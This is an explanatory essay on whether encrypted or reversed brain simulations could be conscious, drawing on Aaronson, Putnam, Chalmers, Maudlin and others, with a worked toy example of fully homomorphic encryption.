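# Whether an encrypted simulation with a lost key, or a reversed simulation, can be conscious

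## Where the question comes from and what it asks

Many philosophers and computer scientists hold that a computer could be conscious if it simulated a human brain in enough detail. Two thought experiments test the limits of this view. In one, the simulation is encrypted and nobody can decrypt it. In the other, the computer runs the simulation backward until no trace of it remains.

In the first scenario, technicians scan a woman's brain, encrypt the data, and load it into a computer that simulates the brain's activity moment by moment. The encryption allows the computer to calculate on scrambled data, so it never unscrambles anything, and whatever it holds looks like a random string of digits. The only decryption key is on a memory stick, which somebody melts before the simulation begins. Losing the key doesn't change the computation. In the simulation, the woman spends an afternoon walking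 by the sea, and the question is whether anyone experiences it.

In the second scenario, the technicians leave out the encryption and use a machine whose every step they can undo. The simulated woman spends an hour in severe pain. The machine then undoes each step, beginning with the last, and after another hour it is back in its exact starting state. She remembers nothing, and no record of what happened remains. She may have suffered once, twice, or not at all.

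### The origin of the two puzzles

Both scenarios come from *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a talk that the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave at an IBM workshop on how the everyday world emerges from quantum physics. He published it on his blog in August 2014 and told readers to take it as entertainment. The talk starts from a remark by Peter Byrne, the biographer of Hugh Everett, whose "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics has observers splitting into several versions of themselves. Byrne thought that nobody could accept this interpretation without first accepting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a mind is a particular computational process. Aaronson had believed both ideas for seven or eight years, and he now wanted to know what a computational process has to do to qualify as conscious.

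Some of Aaronson's test cases were old. In one, each person on earth plays a single neuron by passing slips of paper around, and each simulated second takes several years. In another, a gigantic table lists the brain's response to every possible sequence of stimuli. The encrypted brain was newer, and Aaronson credited it to his former student Andy Drucker. In the comments under a later post, *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Aaronson dated Drucker's idea to a couple of years after the discovery of fully homomorphic encryption, the kind that the first scenario needs. In Drucker's version, the key still exists, but in another galaxy. The question is whether a computation that looks like gibberish to everyone in our galaxy could be producing a mind here.

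Aaronson's reversal case comes from a common practice in quantum programming. Let U be the whole transformation that a quantum computer applies to its starting state to simulate a brain. Programmers often follow such a U with its inverse, U⁻¹, to clear away leftover data that would spoil the rest of the calculation. Together they equal the operation that changes nothing, written U⁻¹U = I. Aaronson asked whether the brain has the same thoughts and feelings a second time during U⁻¹, and whether the second experience would run backward in time compared with the first. Another possibility was that no experience occurs at all, because the whole procedure has no net effect.

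The word "untorture" comes from a later passage of the talk, about the morality of harming a machine whose operations you can reverse. Soon afterwards, a member of the discussion forum LessWrong published a link post, *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, which summarized the talk as a few blunt questions. One was whether an encrypted simulation with a lost key is conscious. Another was "If you 'untorture' a reversible simulation, did it happen?" The member also asked what the untorture would feel like.

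This shortening changed the puzzles. Someone could still fetch a key from another galaxy, so a person who thinks a mind must be readable in principle might accept Drucker's version and reject the one with the lost key. Aaronson had first asked about thoughts and feelings in general, whereas torture also raises the question of whether anybody did wrong.

Resch (2017) described a variant on a mailing list. He imagined giving an encrypted file of his brain state to someone who computes a year of its future and returns the result for decryption. If the encrypted run was conscious, he wrote, it is hard to see how the mind had access to its own states without the key. If it was not, the decrypted file describes a brain with memories of a year that nobody lived through.

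The reversal puzzle had appeared in print four years before the talk, in Davenport and Olum's *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?* (2010). The paper discusses brains that form in a random fluctuation and last long enough to think a few thoughts. A brain that arises as a fluctuation of empty space can send out no lasting signal. Davenport and Olum compared it to a reversible computer that simulates human thought and must then "unthink" it. Suppose 1,000 sealed boxes contain such computers, 10 ordinary computers also simulate human thought, and someone knows she is one of the 1,010. The odds are 100 to 1 that she is in a box if the reversed computations count, but if they never count, she can be certain that she is one of the ordinary ten. Davenport and Olum found neither counting nor excluding the traceless brains entirely satisfactory. Olum spoke at the IBM workshop the day before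 Aaronson, who referred his readers to the paper.

### The basic concepts

Consciousness here means having experiences. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, follow the philosopher Thomas Nagel in calling a system conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that system. Their examples include the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate. Having an experience is different from being able to report it, and the reports are missing in both the encrypted and the reversed simulation. Aaronson opened his talk with a joke about this that he got from the physicist John Preskill. People ask a quantum computer what it felt like to factor a huge number, and whether it noticed itself branching into parallel copies. It replies that it might have known before, but now it can't remember.

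A simulation is a computation whose states correspond, step by step, to the states of a brain and its surroundings. The giant table of responses is not a simulation in this sense, even though it would produce the same behaviour, because it skips the states in between. In an ordinary simulation, an engineer could point to the part of memory that stands for a given neuron. In an encrypted one, the contents of memory correspond to the brain only by way of the key, and it is debatable whether such an indirect link is enough. Philosophers call the relation between a physical process and the computation it carries out "implementation", and they disagree about what it requires.

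Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Campero and colleagues point out that its supporters have not settled what makes two computations the same. For example, two sorting programs that produce the same list by different steps count as the same computation if only inputs and outputs matter, but not if the method matters too.

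These readings give different answers in each puzzle. A simulation that runs forward and then fully backward ends where it began, so its inputs and outputs match those of an idle machine, even though it does an enormous amount of computation. An encrypted simulation has the same inputs and outputs as the plain one once someone decrypts the results, but the machine performs different and far more numerous operations. A functionalist who wants both runs to be conscious therefore needs a standard of sameness loose enough to ignore the extra work of encryption, yet strict enough to tell a reversed run from idleness.

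The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical one. A picture on a screen supervenes on its pixels because it cannot change while every pixel stays the same. Most defenders of simulated minds would accept some such principle, but they still have to say which physical facts count. Melting the memory stick that holds the key changes nothing inside the computer, so losing the key could end the woman's experience only if that experience depended on an object that takes no part in running her.

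Supervenience also leaves open how hard it would be to work out the mental facts from the physical ones. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* argued that even an observer who knew every physical fact could not derive the mental states with any computing power that physics allows. That could be true even if the physical facts fixed the mental ones.

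A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. If the simulated woman felt pain, and pain is enough for moral status, then the rewinding may have hidden a wrong without lessening it. One can worry about this before settling the metaphysics. *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation* (2026), a paper on the foundations of quantum mechanics, takes no position on how consciousness relates to reversibility, but still calls it deeply problematic to manipulate a conscious being to erase its experience.

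Some reasons to protect a simulation also don't depend on its moral status. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, argued that deleting the last copy of an emulated brain should count as murder, whether or not the brain was conscious, because it deprives society of an irreplaceable store of knowledge and experience.

### Why the puzzles concern people who accept simulated minds

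The philosopher John Searle attributes consciousness to the brain's biological causal powers. He denies that even the plain simulation is conscious, so in his view encrypting or reversing it cannot remove any consciousness. The physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks consciousness depends on physics no computer can reproduce, can give the same answer.

The puzzles remain for people who accept that the plain simulation is conscious. In *Can computers become conscious?*, his side of a 2016 debate with Penrose, Aaronson reported that the default answer among the computer scientists and AI researchers he knew was "obviously yes". They reason that brains are machines governed by physics, and that if silicon chips that did the same job replaced a person's neurons one at a time, it is hard to believe that any particular chip would end her consciousness. Aaronson then asked which kinds of computation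 are enough for consciousness. Each puzzle takes a simulation that his colleagues would accept as conscious and changes one feature of it.

| Feature that changes | Case | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | The simulation runs on encrypted data and nobody has the key | The sequence of brain states that the key would reveal |
| Direction | The machine steps backward through the simulation | The states themselves and their order, read from the other end |
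| Lasting effect | The machine runs the simulation and then undoes it completely | Everything that happens up to the turning point |
| Number of copies | The computer runs the simulation three times and takes a majority vote | The program, its input and its output |

The table simplifies these cases. Encryption also changes the amount of work the machine does and the pattern of physical causes inside it, which gives some people grounds to object. Campero and colleagues note that one can reject computational functionalism and still think that a digital machine with the right hardware could be conscious. Someone with that view would judge the encrypted run by whether it keeps the right physical structure.

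Anyone who accepts that the plain simulation is conscious but denies that one of the variants is needs to explain why that variant's distinguishing feature matters. Accepting that all of them are conscious means accepting minds that nobody could ever detect, and it may then be hard to rule out further cases. Aaronson asked whether anybody would even have to consult the table of responses, if it would be conscious. Experiments cannot help much, because the encrypted run produces no readable output and any record that survived a reversal would show that the reversal was incomplete.

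Several kinds of answer recur. Some people hold that the computation is enough for consciousness, so both runs are conscious. One commenter on the LessWrong link post argued that the key only lets others prove it. Others hold that the machine's physical make-up matters, whether that means living tissue, the pattern of causes or some quantum property. In his talk, Aaronson explored the proposal that a conscious process has to be irreversible, leaving marks on the world that nobody can undo. Other answers concern how many experiences there are, or how much experience there is. A second commenter suggested that an encrypted mind is conscious but that the amount of its experience shrinks exponentially with the length of the key. Some people doubt that there is a fact of the matter, since "consciousness" is a human word and may not match any category in nature.

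The two puzzles can have different answers. Someone whose only requirement is that a conscious process be irreversible will reject the perfectly reversed simulation, but not the encrypted one, because an encrypted program on an ordinary computer gives off heat and leaves physical traces like any other program.

### Why copying belongs to the subject

An operator who can encrypt, rewind or restore a simulation can also copy it. To encrypt a brain state, she must first have it as a string of digits, which is easy to copy. Restoring a simulation from a backup also makes a copy. Quantum computers complicate this a little, because physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, but an operator who knows how she prepared a simulation can prepare another. Aaronson treated being able to copy a program as the one empirical difference between existing programs and brains. We know how to copy a program,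 rerun it from a different starting point and move it to other hardware, but so far we can do none of this with a brain.

If a simulation is run more than once, we have to ask how many experiences occur as well as whether it is conscious. An engineer might run the same simulation three times and take a majority vote to catch errors. Those runs could contain three experiences or one, and it is unclear whether it should matter if they take place on different planets or in different centuries. The reversed simulation raises the same question on a single machine, because the backward hour may or may not add an experience to the forward one.

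Copying also raises a problem for the simulated person herself. Aaronson observed in 2013 that someone who knows she is one of several exact copies still wants science to tell her what she will see next. Telling her that she will expect whatever her code causes her to expect doesn't help. Morally, deleting one copy of an emulated brain seems to him at worst like damaging property if another copy exists, since the owner can restore it from the backup. That reasoning leaves open what anyone owes to a copy that spent an hour in pain before being deleted.

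## A rock read as a mind: when a physical process really runs a computation

Whether an encrypted or reversed simulation is conscious depends partly on what it takes for a physical object to run a computation. A natural answer is that the object must pass through states that correspond, one by one, to the states of the computation. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this condition is so weak that every ordinary object meets it for every computation. He had helped found computational functionalism in the 1960s and now thought he could refute it with this argument. If a rock runs every computation, and running the right computation is enough for consciousness, then the rock is conscious.

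### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam's proof concerns finite automata, machines with a fixed list of possible states and a rule for which state follows which. A simulated brain with a limited memory is an enormous machine of this kind. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* before answering it. The proof's main premise is that an ordinary object is never in the same total physical state twice, because signals from its surroundings keep changing it. Anyone can therefore divide a few minutes into intervals and pair the set of physical states that the object passes through in each interval with a state of the machine.

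It takes little to interpret a rock as running a simple computation, such as a two-bit counter. The counter goes from 00 to 01, 10 and 11, then returns to 00. Let r1 be the set of states the rock passes through in the minute after noon, r2 the set for the next minute, and so on.

| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Read as a counter | Read as a counter running down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r1 | 00 | 11 |
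| 12:01 | r2 | 01 | 10 |
| 12:02 | r3 | 10 | 01 |
| 12:03 | r4 | 11 | 00 |

Every minute, the rock moves to the state that the counter's rule requires. When the counter returns to 00 at 12:04, the rock enters a new state, r5, so the entry for 00 becomes "r1 or r5", and longer runs only need longer lists of this kind. The last column pairs the same four minutes with a counter that runs down, and nothing about the rock makes either column more correct than the other. With more rows and another column, the table could list the states of a simulated woman walking by the sea.

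John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that, under a suitable interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer and is not a feature of the physical world. The philosopher Oron Shagrir points out in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that if Putnam is right, a human brain also runs infinitely many automata at once, each of which would constitute a different mind.

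### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the table describes a single run, whereas a machine's rule also covers what would have happened otherwise. If somebody had set a real counter to 10 at noon, it would have moved to 11 a minute later. To set the rock to 10, somebody would have to put it into r3 at noon, and there is no reason to think r4 would follow. The rock went from r3 to r4 under the sunlight and air currents of that particular minute, and a passing cloud could have sent it into a state that isn't in the table.

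Chalmers therefore requires that the system would go to the right next state from any state it could be in, no matter how it got there. This includes states that never come up in the actual run. By this counterfactual test, a videotape of someone's life is not a mind, even though it goes through the same sequence of states.

An object can easily pass the test if the machine takes no input. It then needs only a clock, which ticks through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. Each dial position can stand for a different starting state of the machine, and the ticks that follow can stand for its later states. Chalmers thinks most physical objects contain a dial, since marks on a rock will do, and that probably most contain a clock. He concludes that a machine without input is too simple to describe a mind.

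The test is harder to pass when the computation takes input. If the counter has a reset button, its next state depends on the button as well as on its present state, so a clock that ticks on regardless of the button no longer qualifies. But an object that records every press and produces the right outputs still qualifies, because a long enough table can pair each possible record with a state of the counter. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that always outputs zero. Once it has a dial and an input recorder, it counts as running a program that checks whether each input is a prime number and outputs zero in either case.

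To exclude such cases, Chalmers describes a mind as a machine whose state has many parts. Each part must have its own region of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another in the way the program requires. A real counter stores its two bits in separate circuits, so an engineer can flip the left bit of 01 with a probe and the counter will continue counting from 11. In the rock, "the left bit is 1" means only that the whole rock is in r3 or r4, and "the right bit is 1" only that it is in r2 or r4. No piece of the rock holds either bit, so nobody can change one and leave the other alone.

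Chalmers admits this parts test is imperfect. A contrived system could pass it if every part kept a record of all the other parts at every step. With three parts, such a system would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps, and one that imitated a brain would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. No such system could exist in practice, but Chalmers thinks a perfect definition would still exclude it. The demand for separate regions also looks too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory while a program runs. Chalmers leaves open how far this requirement could be relaxed.

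Searle's wall almost certainly fails these tests too. Chalmers does allow observers some choice, because most systems run several automata at once and an observer can pick which one to describe. So if one computer ran two sufficiently complex AI programs at the same time, Chalmers would expect two minds in the same hardware.

### Who does the work of decoding

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, answers the triviality argument differently. He asks what would happen if a chess player tried to use Niagara Falls to choose her moves. She would need one program to translate the position on the board into a starting state of the waterfall, and another to translate the waterfall's final state into a good move. Aaronson expects that, for any reasonable way of describing the waterfall, these programs would have to compute the move themselves. She could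 then play just as well without the waterfall, which would make it an objective fact that the waterfall has nothing to do with chess.

Computer scientists face a similar difficulty when they compare problems. They often show that problem A is no harder than problem B by translating A into B. This proves nothing if the translator could have solved A by itself, so they restrict the translator, for example to a tiny working memory. Aaronson proposes the same rule for philosophers. Anyone who claims that a waterfall and a chess program perform equivalent computations should provide a translator that could not play chess by itself.

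The rock's table breaks this rule, because whoever filled in the third column had to do the counting. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that, by Putnam's reasoning, a list of consecutive integers runs any program, since one can pair the number N with the program's Nth step. But the pairing is then just a list of the steps. The post adds that other translations don't have to repeat the computation, as when software displays a computer's memory as a picture without redoing the calculations that produced the contents.

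Aaronson's claim about waterfalls is a conjecture about problems whose size can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply to a four-state counter. The decoding test also measures how much work an interpreter would have to do, and it isn't obvious that the existence of a mind should depend on that. Failing the test is better evidence that an interpretation is empty than that there is no mind.

The three tests give different results for some familiar cases.

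| Case | Counterfactual test | Parts test | Decoding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock | Fails | Fails | Fails, because the decoder must contain the whole run |
| A recording of a simulated brain | Fails, because it would play on unchanged | Fails, because its parts don't affect one another | Easy to read, but cannot respond to a new input |
| A giant table of responses | Passes, as far as inputs are concerned | Fails | Passes |
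| An ordinary simulation | Passes | Passes, if data may move around in memory | Passes |

### Olympia and the idle machinery

The counterfactual test makes a person's present experience depend on things that don't happen. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that this is impossible. He starts from three principles, the first two of which a computational theory of consciousness has to accept. The first is that running a certain program on a certain input is enough for, say, a toothache. The second is that nothing has a toothache unless it performs some nontrivial computation. The third, a form of supervenience, is that what someone feels during a period depends only on the physical activity during that period. An inert object with no causal connection to the system therefore can't create or remove a toothache.

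Maudlin then describes a machine, Olympia, for which the three principles conflict. Its core only reproduces the steps that a computer took on one particular run, so it performs no interesting computation and has no toothache. Spare machinery next to the core would take over and continue correctly if the input were different. With this machinery attached, the whole system follows the complete program and should have a toothache. But the input isn't different, so the spare machinery never moves, and the physical activity is the same with or without it.

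Maudlin claims only that the three principles are inconsistent. He doesn't rely on the feeling that such a contraption couldn't be conscious. He has no idea how electrical impulses in neurons produce a toothache, so he gives no weight to the intuition that windmills and old beer cans couldn't produce one.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines a robot that looks at a red square during a run and has a vivid experience of red. An engineer deletes, one at a time, the branches of its program that this run never uses, until the robot can only go through one fixed sequence. If counterfactuals matter to consciousness, the experience of red must fade or vanish along the way, even though each deletion removes only instructions that the robot was not going to execute. Bishop finds this implausible. He concludes that if the original robot is conscious,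 then so is any open physical system, and that functionalism therefore implies that too many things have minds.

Chalmers has objected that the final robot is insensitive to its input and merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies with a robot whose camera link breaks, so that its image memory shows a red square whatever is in front of it. This robot is also insensitive to its surroundings, but its program runs as before, so Bishop argues that its experience should stay the same. This reply proves less than he needs, because the broken link leaves all the program's branches in place, and the robot would still react if somebody changed the image memory directly. Chalmers makes the same point about a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brain would still respond to direct stimulation. The deletions remain the harder case for Chalmers, because they also remove the capacity to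 respond to such direct changes.

Other replies concern what Olympia is doing. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that a system computes something only if its input is an active cause of what it does. Olympia fails this condition, so on his view a computational theory need not imply that she has a toothache. Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, thinks Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the computations that actually take place. If either reply is right, functionalists can keep their theory, but they need an account of computation that includes the causes operating on a particular occasion as well as the program's rule.

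A defender of the counterfactual test could also question how Maudlin applies supervenience, arguing that the spare machinery, though idle, is causally connected to the rest of the system because a different input would set it going. But if somebody cuts that connection, the system no longer follows the full program, and the defender has to say that the cut ended a toothache even though the connection was carrying no signal. The defender can accept this by holding that experience depends on a system's capacities as well as its activity, but must then reject Maudlin's version of supervenience.

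Campero and colleagues classify the problem as an objection to computational functionalism that leaves digital consciousness open. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *RE: Maudlin's argument* listed several ways out: give up computationalism, give up the idea that the mental supervenes on the physical, accept that the idle machine somehow makes a difference, or accept that recordings can be conscious and that any physical process may run any computation. Bruno Marchal (2009), who also took part in the list's repeated discussions of the puzzle, prefers to give up physical supervenience. In his view, consciousness belongs to computations as mathematical objects, and physics itself has to be derived from them.

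### Minds in the dust

Some writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, have accepted that option. In his 1998 essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec observed that a small, fast program makes it practical to interpret a simulation, but that mathematically a gigantic table would do just as well. For any sequence of events, there is a table that turns the passage of time into that sequence, so he concluded that anything can count as a simulation of any possible world.

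Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) presents the same idea through an experiment. A simulated man counts aloud while researchers compute his brain states out of order and on widely scattered machines. He notices nothing, because each state contains the same memories wherever and whenever the researchers compute it. He infers that a mind needs no computer to connect its states, and that suitable events scattered like dust through space and time would be enough.

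The dust theory answers both puzzles in this report's opening scenarios too easily. It implies that the woman in the encrypted simulation would have her afternoon by the sea whether or not the technicians ever switched the computer on. The pain in the other simulation would also be felt whether or not anyone ran it, so running it does no extra harm and stopping it helps nobody. Egan himself has argued that the orderliness of our universe counts against the theory. If every pattern that can be read into the dust is experienced, most observers should find themselves in far messier worlds than ours.

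### The dispute over the mapmaker

One can also conclude from Putnam's argument that computation produces no minds at all. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that physical processes are continuous and contain no symbols until an agent who already has experiences divides them into a finite alphabet of meaningful states. Since computation needs such a "mapmaker", it cannot be the source of experience. Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, not the program it runs.

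Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply to Lerchner's example of a changing voltage that could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the symphony backward and upside down, or a series of stock prices. They agree that nothing in the voltage favours any one of these readings. But a single voltage trace, like the rock's four minutes, is only one sequence of states. A working mechanism also has a definite way of responding to interference, and that doesn't depend on what anyone calls its states.

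They distinguish three tiers of choices that go into describing a computation, which the two-bit counter can illustrate:

- Tier (i) is the choice of labels. An engineer may call a high voltage 1 or 0, and the circuit behaves the same either way.
- Tier (ii) is the choice of what to study. The engineer decides where the counter ends and its surroundings begin, which quantities to measure, and which changes to try out. These choices can be wrong. If she picks a wire that has no influence on the count, her predictions about what happens when she changes its voltage will fail.
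- Tier (iii) is the choice of how finely to divide the states. Here the circuit's own behaviour settles the matter. If 4.9 and 5 volts always lead to the same next state while 0 volts leads to a different one, then 4.9 and 5 belong together.

Ma and Kanai think that Lerchner's objection succeeds against any theory that ties consciousness to labels. They argue that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on structure at tier (iii). They set two necessary conditions for such structure. It must survive any renaming that leaves the system's behaviour intact, as a triangle keeps its angles when you swap the x and y axes. It must also consist of parts that constrain one another and respond in characteristic ways to interference. A recording and a table of responses both fail the second condition. A strip of two metals that bends when it warms up responds reliably, but it also fails because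 it has only one relevant variable. Meeting both conditions isn't enough for consciousness, since even a small artificial network that settles into stored patterns can meet them.

Someone on Lerchner's side can answer that choosing which changes to try is just another way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that a choice at tier (ii) can lead to false predictions, unlike a label, which can never be false. This is a good reason to think that mechanisms have an objective structure, but it doesn't show which of several correct descriptions matters for experience. Ma and Kanai concede that the system doesn't choose its own boundary and variables, and that different theories may select different levels of detail even after someone has fixed these. The remaining disagreement is therefore whether consciousness can depend on a structure that a scientist can identify only after making such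 choices.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, side with Lerchner. They consider an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because its output is true whenever at least one input is. They conclude that what a device computes always depends on the observer. But the observer chooses only the labels, and swapping the labels throughout a computer leaves the pattern of influences among its parts unchanged. A functionalist can say that consciousness depends on this pattern.

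Their more general objection is that a computation shared by two different machines must be an abstract type, and that somebody has to decide which machines belong to it. They think consciousness depends instead on metabolism, through which an organism maintains itself and has a stake in its own survival. But the argument about types would apply equally to shape. Wooden and steel triangles also share an abstract type, yet they were triangular before anyone classified them. To rule out computation, Bishop and Nasuto have to show that it differs from shape in this respect, and the example of the gate doesn't show that.

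Kanai and Ma (2026) make the requirement stricter in a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They say that a system implements a computation if its states follow the computation's rule across the relevant range of inputs and disturbances. To realize the computation intrinsically, it must also do so through distinctions that affect its own behaviour. An observer might devise a code that groups a system's states so that they follow the rule, even though those groupings do not affect how the system works. Such a system implements the computation without realizing it intrinsically, and in their view only intrinsic realization matters for consciousness. An encrypted simulation also needs a code to relate its memory to a brain, so whether it meets the stricter condition depends on how the encrypted calculation works.

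## How a computer can work on data it cannot read

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent over a network, but a computer has to decrypt the data before it can calculate with it. If the technicians had encrypted the simulated woman's brain this way, they would need the key at every step, and melting it would stop the simulation. Simulating her afternoon by the sea without the key requires fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone run any computation on encrypted data and get an encrypted result.

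### Thirty years of partial solutions

Ron Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked in 1978 whether a secure scheme of this kind could exist. Rivest and Adleman had just helped to invent RSA, an encryption method that allows multiplication but not addition of encrypted numbers. RSA raises a number x to a fixed power e, and since xᵉ × yᵉ = (xy)ᵉ, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their product. American Scientist's *Alice and Bob in Cipherspace* (2012) describes a scheme from 2005 that allowed any number of additions but only one multiplication. In 2009 Craig Gentry, a Stanford graduate student, surprised researchers with a complete solution, which allowed any number of both.

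Addition and multiplication are enough because computers work on bits, which are always 0 or 1. The operation AND gives 1 only if both bits are 1, which is the same as multiplying them. "Exclusive or" gives 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, which is the same as adding them and ignoring the carry. Adding 1 in this way turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Programmers can build every other operation from these, as Gentry explains in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*. A scheme that allows unlimited additions and multiplications can therefore run any program, including a brain simulation.

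### Arithmetic with a secret number

Gentry's original scheme uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, found a simpler one that needs only whole numbers. The secret key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, you choose a small number r and a large number q at random and compute

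c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt c, you divide it by p and look at the remainder. As long as r is small enough, the remainder is m + 2r, which is odd if m is 1 and even if m is 0. Cryptographers call this remainder the noise.

A real key would have thousands of digits, but 101 will do for an example. With p = 101, the numbers 712, 512 and 306 all encrypt 1:

- 712 = 1 + 2×2 + 101×7, with noise 5
- 512 = 1 + 2×3 + 101×5, with noise 7
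- 306 = 1 + 2×1 + 101×3, with noise 3

Someone who doesn't know the key can add and multiply these numbers, and the owner of the key can decrypt the results.

| Calculation | Result | Remainder on dividing by 101 | Decrypts to | Should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 712 + 512 | 1,224 | 12 | 0 | 0 (1 exclusive-or 1) |
| 712 × 512 | 364,544 | 35 | 1 | 1 (1 AND 1) |
| 712 × 512 × 306 | 111,550,464 | 4 | 0 | 1 (1 AND 1 AND 1) |

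Adding two ciphertexts adds their noise, and multiplying them multiplies it. The sum of 712 and 512 has noise 5 + 7 = 12, which is even, and their product has noise 5 × 7 = 35, which is odd, so both decrypt correctly. The product of all three ciphertexts has noise 5 × 7 × 3 = 105, which is larger than the key, 101. Dividing by the key therefore leaves a remainder of 4, which is even, so the product decrypts incorrectly. In the published scheme, the noise can also be negative, which lowers the limit on its size to half the key.

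The noise protects the key. Without it, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and anyone could find p by taking the greatest common divisor of a few encryptions, which is easy even for huge numbers. With noise, the encryptions are only near-multiples of p, and nobody knows a fast way to find p from them. The random choices also give each bit a great many possible encryptions, so with a key of realistic size an onlooker can't tell whether two ciphertexts encrypt the same bit. Gentry notes that if onlookers could tell, a quantum computer could efficiently break any fully homomorphic scheme.

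### Refreshing the noise without the key

Decrypting a noisy ciphertext and encrypting the result again would reduce the noise, but it would require the key. Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, avoids revealing the key by running the decryption on encrypted data. Decryption is a computation that takes a ciphertext and a key and returns a bit. The owner publishes an encrypted copy of the key, and the computer runs the decryption program with that copy. Because the program works on encrypted data, its output is a new encryption of the same bit.

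The new ciphertext has noise too, because the decryption program also consists of additions and multiplications, but the amount doesn't depend on how noisy the old ciphertext was. Suppose a computer could refresh 712 × 512 before multiplying it by 306, and that this brought the noise down from 35 to 5. The next product would have noise 15 and would correctly decrypt to 1. (A key as small as 101 leaves no room for a real refresh.)

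Gentry compares the method to a jeweller who doesn't trust her workers. She has them assemble a necklace inside a locked box with built-in gloves, but the gloves stiffen after a minute. So she gives them a second box with the key to the first one locked inside it. They push the first box into the second through a slot, unlock it with the second pair of gloves, and carry on. This works only if unlocking a box takes less than a minute. In the same way, an encryption scheme must be able to run its own decryption program and one more operation before the noise gets too large.

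As it stands, the whole-number scheme can't run its own decryption under encryption, because dividing by p takes too many multiplications. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore publish a hint, a long list of numbers, a few of which add up to almost exactly 1/p. Anyone who knows which numbers to pick can decrypt by adding a few numbers, which is simple enough to run under encryption.

If the woman's computer uses bootstrapping, melting the memory stick therefore destroys only the readable copy of her key. The computer still holds an encrypted copy, which it uses at every refresh. The technicians could have prepared a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but the chain would limit how many successive operations the computer could perform. They would have had to decide in advance how long the simulation could last. They could have avoided this limit by encrypting the key under itself.

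### What the encryption hides

The encryption hides the data but not the program. Anyone watching the woman's computer could normally see that it was running a brain simulation, how many neurons the program allowed for and how many steps it had taken. If the pattern of connections between her neurons were written into the program, they could read that too, but not what the neurons were doing. To hide more, the technicians could use a universal circuit, which takes a description of another program as data and runs that program. If they encrypted the description too, a watcher would learn only the limits on the hidden program's size and running time.

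The computer also performs the same operations whatever the data are. An ordinary program saves time by skipping work, for example when a neuron is silent, but doing so in an encrypted run would reveal something about the data. To find a name in a sorted list, an ordinary computer repeatedly halves the list and checks only a few entries. An encrypted search has to process every entry, because otherwise someone watching would learn that the skipped ones were irrelevant. To choose between results x and y according to a hidden bit b, the computer computes both and combines them as bx + (1 − b)y. The computer would do the same work if the woman were asleep, or if the technicians had encrypted a long row of zeros in place of her brain.

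This affects the arguments about idle machinery. Bishop's engineer deletes the branches of a robot's program that a particular run doesn't use. An encrypted run computes every branch, and without the key the engineer couldn't tell which results the computer was multiplying by zero.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, point out that each step of an encrypted computation produces ciphertexts that decrypt to the corresponding state of the unencrypted computation. They use this to warn neuroscientists that standard analyses of a system's internal activity can miss features it computes with. They also suggest that real brains and neural networks have practical reasons to use simpler formats, since encrypted computation is so slow.

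Decoding with the key takes little work, however long the computation was. Gentry's definition requires this to rule out a scheme where the worker returns the original ciphertexts with a description of the program, leaving the owner to decrypt them and do the calculation herself. Aaronson's chess player at Niagara Falls is in the same position as that owner, because her decoder would have to calculate the move. The decoder for an encrypted brain simulation only takes remainders, or does something equally routine, and does not simulate the brain. An encrypted simulation therefore passes the decoding test for anyone who has the key.

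### Hidden information and absent information

Losing the key doesn't usually remove the information from the computer. In the example with small numbers, suppose someone knows only that the key is an odd three-digit number and that fresh ciphertexts have noise below 10. She can divide the ciphertexts 712, 512 and 306 by every such number. Only 101 leaves a remainder below 10 for all three, so the ciphertexts determine the key and therefore what they mean.

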